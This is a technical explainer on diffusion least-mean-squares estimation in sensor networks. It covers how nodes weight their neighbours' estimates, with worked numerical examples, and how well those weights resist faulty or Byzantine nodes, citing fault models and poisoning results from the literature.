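# Robust diffusion estimation against Byzantine nodes

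## How a network of nodes estimates one quantity

Diffusion estimation is a family of methods that let the members of a network, called nodes, jointly estimate an unknown quantity without a central computer. Each node takes its own noisy measurements, keeps a running estimate, and repeatedly averages it with the estimates of the nodes it is linked to. The quantity may be the position of a chemical leak, the path of a moving target, the parameters of a communications channel, or the set of currently unused radio frequencies. The methods grew out of adaptive filtering, a branch of signal processing that updates estimates as data arrive. A tutorial by Vlaski, Kar and colleagues covers their development from regression problems in the 2000s to recent work in distributed machine learning.

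A central computer is a single point of failure and has to collect every node's data. In a diffusion network, each node communicates only with its neighbours, yet Vlaski and colleagues note that such networks can match the performance of a centralised solution.

But averaging also lets every neighbour move a node's estimate, including one with a broken sensor or, in the worst case, a Byzantine node, which may send any message to do harm. How far a node can protect itself by adjusting each neighbour's share in its average depends on what it averages and when.

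### Learning from one reading at a time

Sayed (2013), in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, starts from a linear model. At time $i$, node $k$ records a number $d_k(i)$ that obeys

$$d_k(i) = u_{k,i}\,w + v_k(i),$$

or, without the subscripts, $d = u \cdot w + v$. Here $w$ is the unknown, a column of $M$ numbers that is the same for every node. The row $u$ also has $M$ numbers, and the node knows them; they fix how strongly each entry of $w$ shows up in the reading. The last term, $v$, is noise. It averages to zero, it has a variance $\sigma_k^2$ that may differ from node to node, and its value at one node and one moment is independent of its value at any other. In the simplest case $M = 1$ and $u = 1$, and the node just measures $w$ with some error.

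The model applies to more problems than it may seem to, such as locating a leak. A node knows its own position $p$ and can roughly measure the distance $r$ and direction $u$ to the leak, which is at position $w$. The distance is the length of $w - p$ along $u$, so $r = u \cdot (w - p) + v$, where $v$ is noise. Adding $u \cdot p$ to both sides gives $d = u \cdot w + v$, with $d = r + u \cdot p$.

How should a node judge a candidate value $x$ for the unknown? A natural test is how badly $x$ predicts the node's readings, on average:

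$$J_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\,(d - u\,x)^2 = \sigma_k^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big(u\,(w - x)\big)^2 .$$

The second form follows because the noise is independent of $u$ and averages to zero. It shows that the true value $w$ has the smallest expected error of any candidate, and that this error equals the noise variance. The node could solve for $w$ directly if the statistics of its data were known, but usually it has only a stream of single readings.

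The least-mean-squares (LMS) filter makes do with those. It computes the slope of the squared prediction error from the latest reading alone, and takes a small step downhill:

$$w_{k,i} = w_{k,i-1} + \mu\, u_{k,i}^{\mathsf T}\,\big[d_k(i) - u_{k,i}\,w_{k,i-1}\big].$$

The node predicts the new reading from its old estimate, then shifts the estimate in the direction of $u$ by a fraction $\mu$ of the prediction error. This fraction is called the step size. Suppose $u = 1$, the old estimate is 0.90, the new reading is 1.10 and the step size is 0.1. The prediction is 0.20 too low, so the estimate rises by 0.02 to 0.92. The node doesn't move all the way to 1.10 because most of the error may be noise.

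A small step filters noise well but makes learning slow. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Doostmohammadian, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026) also describes this trade-off for diffusion networks. Sayed keeps the step constant rather than starting with large steps and shrinking them towards zero, because vanishing steps eventually stop the learning and the network could no longer follow a moving target. With a constant step, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value because each new reading brings new noise.

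### Adapt, then combine

So far no node has spoken to any other. Diffusion adds a second step in which they do.

The neighbourhood of node $k$, written $\mathcal{N}_k$, consists of every node that has a direct link to $k$, together with $k$ itself. For each member $\ell$ of the neighbourhood, node $k$ holds a combination weight $a_{\ell k}$, the share it gives to that member's estimate. The weights are non-negative, they sum to one, and nodes outside the neighbourhood get zero. In the adapt-then-combine version of diffusion LMS, every node does the following at each time $i$:

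$$\psi_{k,i} = w_{k,i-1} + \mu\, u_{k,i}^{\mathsf T}\,\big[d_k(i) - u_{k,i}\,w_{k,i-1}\big] \qquad \text{(adapt)}$$

$$w_{k,i} = a_{kk}\,\psi_{k,i} + \sum_{\ell \neq k} a_{\ell k}\,\psi_{\ell,i} \qquad \text{(combine)}$$

The first line is the same LMS correction as before, but its result, $\psi$, is now an intermediate estimate, which each node sends to its neighbours. In the second line, each node takes a weighted average of its own $\psi$ and those it receives, and the next correction starts from that average. If a node gives its own $\psi$ a weight of one and all others zero, it runs plain LMS.

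Nodes can also do the two steps in the opposite order. Doostmohammadian and colleagues report that adapting first gives the lower squared error, because each node damps its own error before mixing. Sayed proves the lower error for weights that sum to one both over the neighbours a node receives from and over those it sends to. In a fuller version of the algorithm, nodes also exchange their raw readings. The version above exchanges only estimates, which takes less communication but leaves each node without the data behind its neighbours' estimates.

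The repetition matters as much as the averaging. Each neighbour's estimate already reflects its own neighbours' estimates from the previous round, so in a connected network a reading taken anywhere eventually influences every node. This spread of information is the "diffusion" in diffusion estimation. The nodes do not have to agree exactly, and each one's estimate stays near $w$ with its own small error.

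What remains is to pick the weights. The oldest recipes fix them in advance from the layout of the network. If $n_k$ is the number of nodes in the neighbourhood of $k$, counting $k$, then the uniform or averaging rule sets

$$a_{\ell k} = \frac{1}{n_k}$$

for every member, while the Metropolis rule gives each neighbour

$$a_{\ell k} = \frac{1}{\max(n_k, n_\ell)}$$

and leaves the remainder to the node itself. Both are easy to compute. They differ in who ends up with influence. Under the uniform rule, a node with many links enters many averages, and over time its data count for more across the network, in proportion to the size of its neighbourhood. Metropolis weights are symmetric (the share $k$ gives $\ell$ equals the share $\ell$ gives $k$), and the effect is that every node's data carry the same long-run influence. Sayed lists several more rules of this kind, among them one that favours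 well-connected neighbours on purpose.

### What cooperation is worth

To compare a cooperating network with a set of loners one needs a measure of accuracy. The usual choice is mean-square deviation (MSD), the average squared distance between a node's estimate and the true value once the algorithm has settled:

$$\mathrm{MSD}_k = \lim_{i \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert w - w_{k,i} \rVert^2 .$$

*Diffusion Strategies Outperform Consensus Strategies for Distributed Estimation over Adaptive Networks* (2012) defines the MSD of a whole network as the plain average of this figure over its nodes. The MSD measures error relative to the true value $w$. An engineer running a simulation can compute it, and a theorist can derive it, but a node in the field can't because it doesn't know $w$.

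For a single node running LMS alone with a small step size, the MSD is approximately $\mu M \sigma_k^2 / 2$, where $\mu$ is the step size, $M$ is the number of unknowns and $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance. With one unknown, a step size of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1, the MSD is 0.005, or a typical error of about 0.07.

Now let $N$ nodes cooperate. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries*, give the approximation

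$$\mathrm{MSD} \approx \frac{\mu M}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \sigma_k^2\right),$$

which is the average for $N$ loners divided by $N$. Ten nodes with the numbers above would bring the MSD from 0.005 down to 0.0005, and the typical error from 0.07 to about 0.02.

The factor of $N$ comes from the same arithmetic that makes the mean of many measurements better than one. Write $\varepsilon_k$ for the error of node $k$, and suppose each error has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The squared error of the average is

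$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \varepsilon_k\right)^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,\varepsilon_k^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k \neq \ell}\mathbb{E}\,\varepsilon_k\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{s^2}{N},$$

because for independent errors all the cross terms are zero: one node errs upwards as another errs downwards, and they cancel. The divisor is the size of the whole network and not of one neighbourhood, which may seem too good for a node with three or four links. Small steps are what make it possible. They let new noise in slowly, and in the meantime many rounds of averaging spread the old noise over everyone.

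Averaging over ten nodes cuts the variance to 10% of its original value if their errors are independent. If the errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, say because the same gust of wind disturbed all the sensors, the cross terms would not be zero and averaging would cut the variance only to 28%. Adding more nodes with the same correlation would never push it below 20%.

The gain is also an average over the network, and a particular node can lose by joining. For example, suppose five nodes have equal long-run influence, four with a noise variance of 1 and one with an unusually good sensor and a variance of 0.1. The mean variance is 0.82, and a fifth of that is 0.164, so the four ordinary nodes do about six times better than alone. The good one does 64% worse because it averages its cleaner data equally with the others'. Sayed proves that diffusion never has a higher network-wide MSD than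 separate LMS filters, provided the nodes share a step size and data statistics and use weights of the balanced kind that Metropolis produces. That result doesn't guarantee that every node does at least as well as it would alone, and it assumes that all of them follow the algorithm.

### A node with four neighbours

An example shows the effect of fixed weights when one neighbour is Byzantine. The unknown is a single number whose true value is 1. One node's last estimate was 1.00, which is correct, though the node cannot know this. A noisy reading has just moved its estimate to 1.02. Three of its four neighbours are honest and send their own corrected estimates.

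| Source of the estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| The node itself, after adapting | 1.02 |
| First honest neighbour | 0.97 |
| Second honest neighbour | 0.98 |
| Third honest neighbour | 1.05 |
| Fourth neighbour, possibly bad | ? |

Without the fourth neighbour, the other four values average 1.005, which is closer to the truth than any one of them. If the fourth neighbour is sound and sends, for example, 1.00, the uniform average of all five values is 1.004.

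Suppose it sends 11. Uniform weights are one fifth each, and the node computes

$$\frac{1.02 + 0.97 + 0.98 + 1.05 + 11}{5} = \frac{15.02}{5} = 3.004 .$$

Although four of the five values are within 0.05 of the truth, the one wild value makes the average three times the true value. The squared error of the average is about 4.0, some ten thousand times the 0.0004 for the node's own value of 1.02. The error also has no upper limit. If the fourth neighbour sends $x$, the average is $(4.02 + x)/5$, so each extra unit in $x$ adds 0.2 to the estimate. Anyone who controls that message and knows or can guess the other four values can therefore choose the node's estimate.

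Metropolis weights would not have prevented this. If the fourth neighbour belongs to a neighbourhood of ten and no other neighbourhood is larger than five, its share drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the node's own share rises to 0.3, and the combined estimate is 2.006. The estimate improves only because the bad neighbour happens to have many links. If its neighbourhood had five or fewer nodes, its share would still be 0.2.

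The node starts its next correction from 3.004. With $u = 1$, a step size of 0.1 and a reading near 1, the correction lowers its estimate only to about 2.80. The node sends this estimate to its three honest neighbours, which average it in the same way, so the error spreads.

Takahashi, Yamada and Sayed (2010), in *Diffusion Least-Mean Squares With Adaptive Combiners*, raised a milder form of this complaint, about noisy rather than hostile sensors. Rules based only on the network's layout ignore the quality of the data, so a poor sensor's estimates spread through the entire network. A node would do better to give less weight to its noisier neighbours, and a node with a poor sensor should give more weight to neighbours with good ones. Lopes and Sayed (2008), in *Diffusion Least-Mean Squares Over Adaptive Networks*, had already suggested letting nodes learn which of the others are reliable,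 which points towards weights that fall as a neighbour's measured error rises. In the example, almost any sensible measure of error would single out the 11. But the error that matters is the distance to the true value, which no node can measure.

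## Weights that fall as a neighbour's measured error rises

A node can estimate a neighbour's noise more easily than the neighbour's distance from the true value. If the node knew how noisy each neighbour was, it could find the best weights with a short calculation.

### The best weights for known noise

When node $\ell$ adapts, it shifts its estimate by $\mu\,u^{\mathsf T}$ times its prediction error. Close to the true value that error is almost pure noise, so every step adds a fresh noise term, $\mu\,u^{\mathsf T}v$, to the estimate the node sends out. The expected squared size of this term is

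$$\gamma_\ell^2 = \mu_\ell^2\,\sigma_\ell^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u_\ell\rVert^2 ,$$

which Sayed calls the noise-data variance product. It grows with the sensor's noise, with the step size and with the typical length of the row $u$.

Node $k$ then averages the estimates with weights $a_{\ell k}$. If the noise terms are independent, the cross terms vanish and the fresh noise in the average has expected squared size $\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}^2\gamma_\ell^2$. The task is to make this sum as small as possible while the weights still add up to one. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives

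$$2\,a_{\ell k}\,\gamma_\ell^2 = \lambda \quad\text{for every } \ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_{\ell k} = \frac{\gamma_\ell^{-2}}{\sum_{m\in\mathcal{N}_k}\gamma_m^{-2}} .$$

Each weight is proportional to the inverse of the neighbour's variance product, $\gamma_m^2$. *Optimal Combination Rules for Adaptation and Learning over Networks* (Tu and Sayed, 2011) derives this relative-variance rule for nodes that share a step size and data statistics. The noise variance left after averaging is $1/\sum_m \gamma_m^{-2}$.

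Four estimates with variance products 1, 1, 1 and 100 have inverses 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, which add up to 3.01, so the three good estimates get a weight of 0.332 each and the noisy one gets 0.0033. The weighted average has a variance of 0.3322. Equal weights would give $(1+1+1+100)/16 = 6.44$, which is worse than any one of the good estimates alone. Leaving out the noisy estimate gives 0.3333, so even a very noisy neighbour adds a little information, as long as its errors are only noise.

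Tu and Sayed derive the rule by minimising only the first term of the network's MSD, so it does not minimise the MSD exactly. The full sum also contains the noise left over from all earlier rounds and is hard to minimise over the weights. Sayed justifies keeping only the first term by proving that the full sum is at most a constant times that term, and the constant does not depend on the weights.

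Zhao and Sayed (2012), in *Performance Limits for Distributed Estimation Over LMS Adaptive Networks*, go after the long-run error instead. For small steps and shared data statistics they find

$$\mathrm{MSD} \approx \frac{\mu M}{2}\sum_k y_k^2\,\sigma_k^2 ,$$

where $y_k$ is the long-run influence of node $k$ and the influences sum to one. This is the same minimisation again, with the same answer: influence should be proportional to $1/\sigma_k^2$. A variant of the Metropolis rule, called the Hastings rule, achieves it. In the earlier network of four ordinary nodes and one good one, with variances of 1 and 0.1, equal influence left a factor of 0.164, and the good node lost by joining. With the best influences the factor is $1/(4+10) = 0.071$, so the good node, at 0.1 on its own, gains as well.

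### Learning the weights from the messages

Nodes rarely know these variances in advance. Zhao and Sayed make the Hastings rule adaptive by having each node estimate its own noise from its prediction errors and send the result to its neighbours. This works only if the neighbours report truthfully.

The relative-variance rule has an adaptive version that needs no report. Sayed starts from the fact that, once the network has settled, the average squared length of a neighbour's latest correction, $\lVert\psi_{\ell,i}-w_{\ell,i-1}\rVert^2$, is close to $\gamma_\ell^2$. Node $k$ receives $\psi_{\ell,i}$ but never sees $w_{\ell,i-1}$, the neighbour's estimate before the correction, so it puts its own last estimate in that place. It then keeps a moving average of the squared distance:

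$$\gamma_{\ell k}^2(i) = (1-\nu)\,\gamma_{\ell k}^2(i-1) + \nu\,\lVert\psi_{\ell,i}-w_{k,i-1}\rVert^2 ,$$

$$a_{\ell k}(i) = \frac{1/\gamma_{\ell k}^2(i)}{\sum_{m} 1/\gamma_{m k}^2(i)} .$$

These are distance-based weights. The forgetting factor $\nu$ sets the length of the memory, which is roughly $1/\nu$ rounds. (Some of the papers describe $\nu$ as close to one, which in this formula would mean almost no memory, but their simulations use values between 0.05 and 0.2.)

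With this substitution, the node measures the gap between $\psi_{\ell,i}$ and $w_{k,i-1}$, which is the neighbour's correction plus the disagreement that already existed between the two nodes. That disagreement is small among honest nodes that have settled near the same value.

In simulations, the approximation added little error. Tu and Sayed used a random network of 15 nodes whose noise variances ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.3, with a step size of 0.1 and a forgetting factor of 0.2. The adaptive weights reached the same error as weights computed from the true variances. Zhao, Tu and Sayed (2011), in *Diffusion Adaptation Over Networks Under Imperfect Information Exchange and Non-Stationary Data*, added noise to the links. This noise enters the variance product as an extra term, so a neighbour with a noisy link loses weight just as one with a noisy sensor does. They simulated 20 nodes with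 a step size of 0.01 and a forgetting factor of 0.05, and averaged 50 runs. The known-variance rule had the lowest MSD, ahead of the uniform and Metropolis rules, and the MSD of the adaptive version was only slightly higher. The adaptive version converged more slowly because the nodes had to learn the weights as well as the unknown.

### The adaptive combiners of 2010

Takahashi and colleagues had already treated the choice of weights as a problem from classical statistics, minimum-variance unbiased estimation. A node wants the weighted average that is closest to $w$ on average, and it doesn't know $w$. But if every neighbour's estimate is correct on average and the weights sum to one, then $w$ drops out of the calculation and only the covariances of the errors remain. Let $Q$ be the matrix of those covariances within the neighbourhood and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. The best weights are

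$$a = \frac{Q^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}Q^{-1}\mathbf 1} .$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, $Q$ is diagonal and the formula gives inverse-variance weights again. It also covers correlated errors, which the relative-variance rule ignores. Suppose three estimates each have variance 1, and two of them always make the same error. The combined variance is lowest, at 0.50, when the independent estimate gets half the weight and the other two share the rest. Inverse-variance weighting would give each estimate a third, for a variance of 0.56.

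A node learns $Q$ from how much its neighbours' estimates change between rounds. If successive estimates were uncorrelated and had the same distribution, the expected squared change would be twice the variance. The node then adjusts its weights in small steps to reduce the variance, with a limit on the step size that keeps every weight non-negative.

Takahashi and colleagues tested the method on a network with 35 links and a sparser one with 16. Noise and signal strength varied from node to node in both. They averaged 200 independent runs and compared the new weights with several fixed rules, an earlier adaptive method that tunes a single number per node, and an algorithm that passes one estimate around a ring. On the denser network, the new weights had the lowest steady-state MSD but converged a little more slowly. Every neighbour gave a small weight to node 5, which had a comparatively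 poor signal-to-noise ratio, while node 10, which had a good one, got large weights. On the sparser network, the fixed rules gained less from cooperation, but the new weights still did well.

Tu and Sayed later compared this method with their own in the 15-node network and got a lower error with theirs. They attributed the difference to how the 2010 method approximates $Q$.

Takahashi and colleagues also proved that, with small enough steps, every node's estimate converges on average to $w$ under any non-negative weights that sum to one, even random weights that change over time. For honest nodes, this is nearly a guarantee against bad weights. However, the proof assumes that the weights are independent of the estimates, whereas an adaptive rule computes the weights from the estimates. It also assumes that every node corrects its estimate with real data, which a Byzantine node need not do.

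### What the derivations assume

The calculations so far require unbiased estimates. A neighbour's errors may be large at any moment, but they must average to zero. Variance doesn't measure a constant offset, so a neighbour that is always wrong by the same amount can have a very low variance.

They also need errors that are independent between nodes and over time. Takahashi and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic for the rows $u$, but their predicted error curves were only slightly below the simulated ones.

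The statistics must also stay stable long enough for the nodes to learn them. Before the estimates have settled, the distance between two nodes' estimates mostly reflects how far each is from settling. *A Strategy for Adjusting Combination Weights over Adaptive Networks* (2013) therefore has each node run a statistical test to detect when the network has settled, and only then switch to relative-variance weights.

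With a moving average, a neighbour also loses weight faster than it regains it. Suppose a neighbour's average squared distance is 1 and its newest squared distance jumps to 100. With a forgetting factor of 0.05, the average rises to 5.95 in a single round and the neighbour loses most of its weight. If the average is instead 100 and new squared distances drop to 1, the average takes about 90 rounds to fall to 2. This slow recovery is a reasonable precaution with a sensor that fails now and then.

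### Neighbours with a different target

Researchers soon put the distance-based formula to a second use, in networks where the nodes do not all estimate the same quantity. Half of the nodes may be tracking one target and half another, and no node knows which neighbours share its target. Averaging across the two groups makes both estimates wrong.

Zhao and Sayed (2012), in *Clustering via Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, looked for the weights that bring a node's next estimate closest to its own target, $w_k$. The exact solution again involves a full matrix of error products. They dropped the off-diagonal entries, which are hard to evaluate, and this left weights proportional to $1/\mathbb{E}\lVert w_k-\psi_{\ell,i}\rVert^2$. Because the node doesn't know $w_k$, they replaced it with the node's last estimate, which gives exactly the distance-based rule.

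The expected squared distance between a neighbour's estimate and a target is the estimate's variance plus its squared bias, so this derivation no longer needs unbiased neighbours. A neighbour with a perfect sensor but a different target gets a small weight because its estimate is far from the node's own target.

Zhao and Sayed describe learning in two stages. At first the estimates are far apart, so each node gives nearly all the weight to itself and learns from its own data. As the estimates of nodes with the same target approach that target, they become close enough for the nodes to begin cooperating. This requires different targets to be further apart than a distance that grows with the step size and the noise. The starting estimates must be that far apart too, so that nodes do not begin by giving weight to neighbours whose estimates merely happen to be close.

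One simulation had 20 nodes, half with a target $\theta$ of three numbers and half with $-\theta$, and used a step size of 0.05 and a forgetting factor of 0.1. After the network had settled, every link with a weight of at least 0.05 joined nodes with the same target. Over 50 runs, the mean-square deviation (MSD) with these adaptive weights was about 5 decibels lower than without cooperation, or roughly a third as large, whereas uniform weights failed badly.

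*Diffusion LMS over Multitask Networks* (2014) refined the idea by measuring the distance from where one more correction would take the node's own estimate. Zhao and Sayed (2014) proved in *Distributed Clustering and Learning Over Networks* that, for a later scheme, the chance of misjudging a neighbour falls exponentially as the step sizes shrink. *Decentralized Clustering and Linking by Networked Agents* (2016) credits a scheme of this kind with more robust clustering because it separates the sorting of neighbours from the estimation, so tracking errors do not affect the sorting.

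A faulty node that is stuck on one value looks just like a node with a different target, so the rule should cut it off in the same way. Li and colleagues report that earlier researchers considered diffusion LMS resilient to Byzantine nodes for this reason, assuming that an attacker would send a fixed false value.

### Three quantities called "error"

In the literature, "error" refers to at least three different measurements: the noise variance of a neighbour's data, the distance between the neighbour's estimate and the node's own, and the loss on the node's own data, meaning how badly an estimate predicts the node's readings.

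Zayyani and Korki (2016), in *Weighted diffusion LMP algorithm for distributed estimation in non-uniform noise conditions*, use prediction loss to set the weights. Each node adjusts its weights in small steps that reduce its own squared prediction error. In their simulation of 10 nodes and 50 unknowns, noisier sensors ended up with lower weights, as they do under the relative-variance rule.

In a settled network of honest nodes with one target, a poor sensor tends to do badly on all three measures, so the choice among them matters little. In other conditions, the measures can rank neighbours differently. If a node's own estimate has drifted to 3 while the true value is 1, a neighbour with a perfect estimate is at a squared distance of 4 from the node's estimate, while a neighbour at 3.1 is at 0.01. Comparing each neighbour's estimate with the node's readings would favour the perfect neighbour,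 because the readings still scatter around the true value.

They also differ when a neighbour sends 11 every time. In the running example, the true value is 1 and the step size is 0.1. The node's last estimate was 1.00 and its newest reading was 1.20.

| Measure of error | What it compares | Result for a constant 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance, as reported | The neighbour's predictions with the neighbour's own readings | Whatever the neighbour reports |
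| Noise variance, from round-to-round changes | The neighbour's message with its previous one | 0 |
| Distance | The neighbour's estimate with the node's last estimate | 100 |
| Loss on own data | The neighbour's prediction with the node's own reading | 96 |

The 2010 combiners are weak against a neighbour that always sends the same value. A constant message has zero variance, so the minimum-variance solution gives it all the weight, and the receiving node's estimate would drift towards 11. Takahashi and colleagues designed the method for noisy sensors with unbiased estimates, whereas a constant 11 is biased and has no noise.

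### The fixed message under distance-based weights

Distance-based weights handle the same message very well. The node compares all five values with its last estimate of 1.00:

| Source of the estimate | Value | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The node itself, after adapting | 1.02 | 0.0004 | 0.384 |
| First honest neighbour | 0.97 | 0.0009 | 0.171 |
| Second honest neighbour | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.384 |
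| Third honest neighbour | 1.05 | 0.0025 | 0.061 |
| Fourth neighbour | 11 | 100 | 0.0000015 |

The inverse squared distances sum to about 6,511, of which the fourth neighbour contributes 0.01. The combined estimate is 0.998, compared with 3.004 under uniform weights. The third honest neighbour gets a low weight because of one unlucky reading. The moving average evens out such readings over time.

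These are the weights for the first round if all the moving averages start at zero, since the forgetting factor then cancels. If the fourth neighbour had behaved well until now, with an average squared distance of 0.001, a forgetting factor of 0.1 would raise its average to about 10 and give it a weight of 0.000015. This is ten times the first-round weight, but it would still move the estimate by only 0.00015.

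A more distant message shifts the estimate even less, because its weight varies inversely with the square of its distance while its pull grows only in proportion to that distance. A message of 11 shifts the estimate by about 0.000015, and a message of 101 shifts it by a tenth of that.

This result depends on the node's starting estimate. Suppose its last estimate was 10.9, perhaps because it started from a random value. A reading of 1 moves its own estimate to 9.91. The squared distance from 10.9 is then 0.98 for the node's own new estimate, about 98 for the honest neighbours' estimates near 1, and 0.01 for the faulty neighbour's constant 11. The faulty neighbour gets 99% of the weight, the combined estimate is 10.99, and the node stays near 11 for as long as the faulty neighbour keeps sending 11. Requiring starting estimates to be well apart rules out this case among honest nodes, but a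 Byzantine node need not obey that requirement. Li and colleagues show that a Byzantine node can also vary its message to stay close to a neighbour's estimate and lead that estimate away from the truth.

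## Random impairment and deliberate deception

A message that follows the node's estimate depends on that estimate, while a constant 11 does not. The usual definitions of faults and attacks are based on the same difference.

Random impairment is noise or a fault that replaces a node's own reading or outgoing message $x$ with $g(x,\xi)$, where the rule $g$ does not depend on the other nodes and $\xi$ is a random draw independent of everything else in the network. *CAFD*, a paper on diagnosing sensor faults, describes the common ones in roughly this form. A biased sensor adds a constant, an erratic one adds zero-mean noise with a high variance, and a stuck one outputs a constant whatever $x$ is. The link noise and rounding errors that Zhao and colleagues studied are also random impairments.

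A Byzantine node can send any value to a neighbour at any time, and can send different values to different neighbours. It can compute these values from every reading, estimate and weight in the network so far. The values can be constants or noise, so a defence that works against every Byzantine node also works against a node with a random fault. However, a defence that works against random faults may not work against Byzantine nodes.

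The term "Byzantine" does not imply a motive. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army with traitors among its generals, but its subject is malfunctioning computers that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. A sensor stuck at 11 sends its neighbours the same readings whether it has corroded or somebody has tampered with it.

### From a bad sensor to a false message

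Several cases fall between ordinary noise and deliberate deception. In the running example, the true value is 1, $u = 1$ and the step size is 0.1. Suppose the bad neighbour's own last estimate was 1.00.

| What goes wrong | Reading | Message sent |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Sensor that records pure noise | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Sensor stuck at 11 | 11 | 2.00 |
| Transmitter stuck at 11 | any | 11 |
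| Reading corrupted on purpose | 101 | 11 |
| False message | any | anything, and not the same to everyone |

The pure-noise case comes from *Distributed Incremental Least Mean-Square for Parameter Estimation using Heterogeneous Adaptive Networks* (Farhid, Shamsi and Sedaaghi, 2017), in which a damaged or attacked sensor records $d = v$ instead of $d = u \cdot w + v$. A healthy sensor would record the same data if the true $w$ were zero, so a node that runs LMS correctly on this data learns zero. Its estimate is therefore biased, but the derivation of the relative-variance weights assumed unbiased neighbours.

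A stuck sensor does less harm at first than a stuck transmitter, because the node still takes small steps and averages with its neighbours. But corrupted data can do as much harm as a false message if the corruption is large enough. This is called data poisoning, which *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines as a participant following the algorithm correctly on bad data. If the network is estimating a single unknown, there is a reading that would make the node send any given message. To hit a chosen value, however, the attacker has to know the node's estimate and step size. Every neighbour also receives the same message, and a sensor with a limited range may be unable to output the reading required.

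Farhadkhani and colleagues found that those restrictions help the honest nodes little in the worst case. They studied a central server with $n$ workers, $f$ of them corrupt, where $f$ is less than half of $n$. For a broad class of learning problems, the smallest error that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to $f/n$ and to how much the honest workers' data differ. This error is of the same order whether corrupt workers can send anything or must report honestly on arbitrary data.

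Plain averaging can outperform robust aggregation when corruption is milder. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten nodes in a diffusion-type network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each node held images of a single digit, and one node had wrong labels (9 for 0, 8 for 1 and so on). Plain averaging with Metropolis weights performed well on both network layouts tested, while five robust aggregators did much worse than it on one of them. The paper's proof assumes that wrong labels can disturb a node's learning only to a limited extent, which is reasonable when there are ten possible labels. Readings in diffusion LMS have no such limit unless the sensor imposes one, so the result does not justify plain averaging in general.

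A paper's terminology does not reliably show which case it treats. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Distributed recursive binary identification under tampering and non-persistent excitation*, use "Byzantine tampering" for an attacker that flips each sensor's one-bit output with a fixed, known probability. By the definition above, this is random impairment. The algorithm can correct for it, and a bit that flips 90% of the time is as informative as one that flips 10% of the time. The bit carries no information only when the probability is 50%. An attacker free to choose when to flip bits would be much harder to correct for.

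Among nodes that send false messages, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, call a node malicious if it must send the same value to every neighbour, and Byzantine if it can send different values to different neighbours. The distinction depends on the communication hardware. *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) explains that a radio broadcast sends all neighbours the same message, whereas separate links let a node send each neighbour a different one.

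### What an adversary can add to noise

Unlike random noise, an adversary that knows a neighbour's estimate can choose how far from that estimate to place its own message. In LeBlanc and colleagues' model, malicious nodes may know every value, the whole network layout, the update rules and one another's plans. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such an attacker is largely fictitious, because real participants see only local information. The assumption is still useful for proving a defence sound, because the proof then doesn't depend on keeping information from the attacker. It is less useful for showing that a defence will fail in practice, so Li and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker that sees only the estimates nodes exchange and has to infer the rest. This attacker misled some of its neighbours, though fewer than the attacker with full knowledge did.

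An adversary also has a goal, so it can keep pushing in the same direction. A hundred pushes of 0.01 in one direction add up to 1, while a hundred random pushes of that size mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.1. An attacker can also wait until the network has settled before it starts, whereas a fault would start then only by chance. Li and colleagues show that their attack works just as well from such a late start.

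Accomplices can send matching values, so that a lie looks like independent confirmation. A subtler deception is to send different messages to different neighbours, which can hide who is lying. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first receives "attack", but the second tells him that the commander's order was "retreat". The first cannot tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. Lamport and colleagues prove that $m$ traitors can defeat any such scheme with fewer than $3m+1$ generals, unless messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. In a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

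The one-third limit from the Byzantine generals problem doesn't carry over directly to diffusion networks. The generals have to agree on an order that only the commander knows, whereas every node in a diffusion network has its own readings.

### How many neighbours may be bad

Most guarantees against Byzantine nodes assume a limit on their number. An F-local bound allows each honest node at most $F$ Byzantine neighbours, while an F-total bound allows at most $F$ Byzantine nodes in the whole network. The F-local bound suits large networks better because it restricts only neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues simulated 100 nodes, four of them Byzantine and placed so that no honest node had more than one Byzantine neighbour, so $F = 1$ was enough. If links change over time, the bound has to hold at every moment.

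The number of bad neighbours must be assumed to be bounded, because the possible error has no limit once half of a node's sources can be bad. Suppose a node has no data of its own and must rely on four neighbours, two of which send 1 and two of which send 11. Either pair could be the honest one. The messages are identical in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both, and in one of them that answer is off by at least 5. If the second pair sends 1,001 instead, the error in one of the cases is at least 500.

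*Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a method in which each node judges its neighbours' conflicting estimates by testing them on its own data. All of the neighbours may be Byzantine, so the method needs no bound on their number. Methods that rely on honest neighbours outnumbering Byzantine ones, or that discard a set number of messages, do need a bound.

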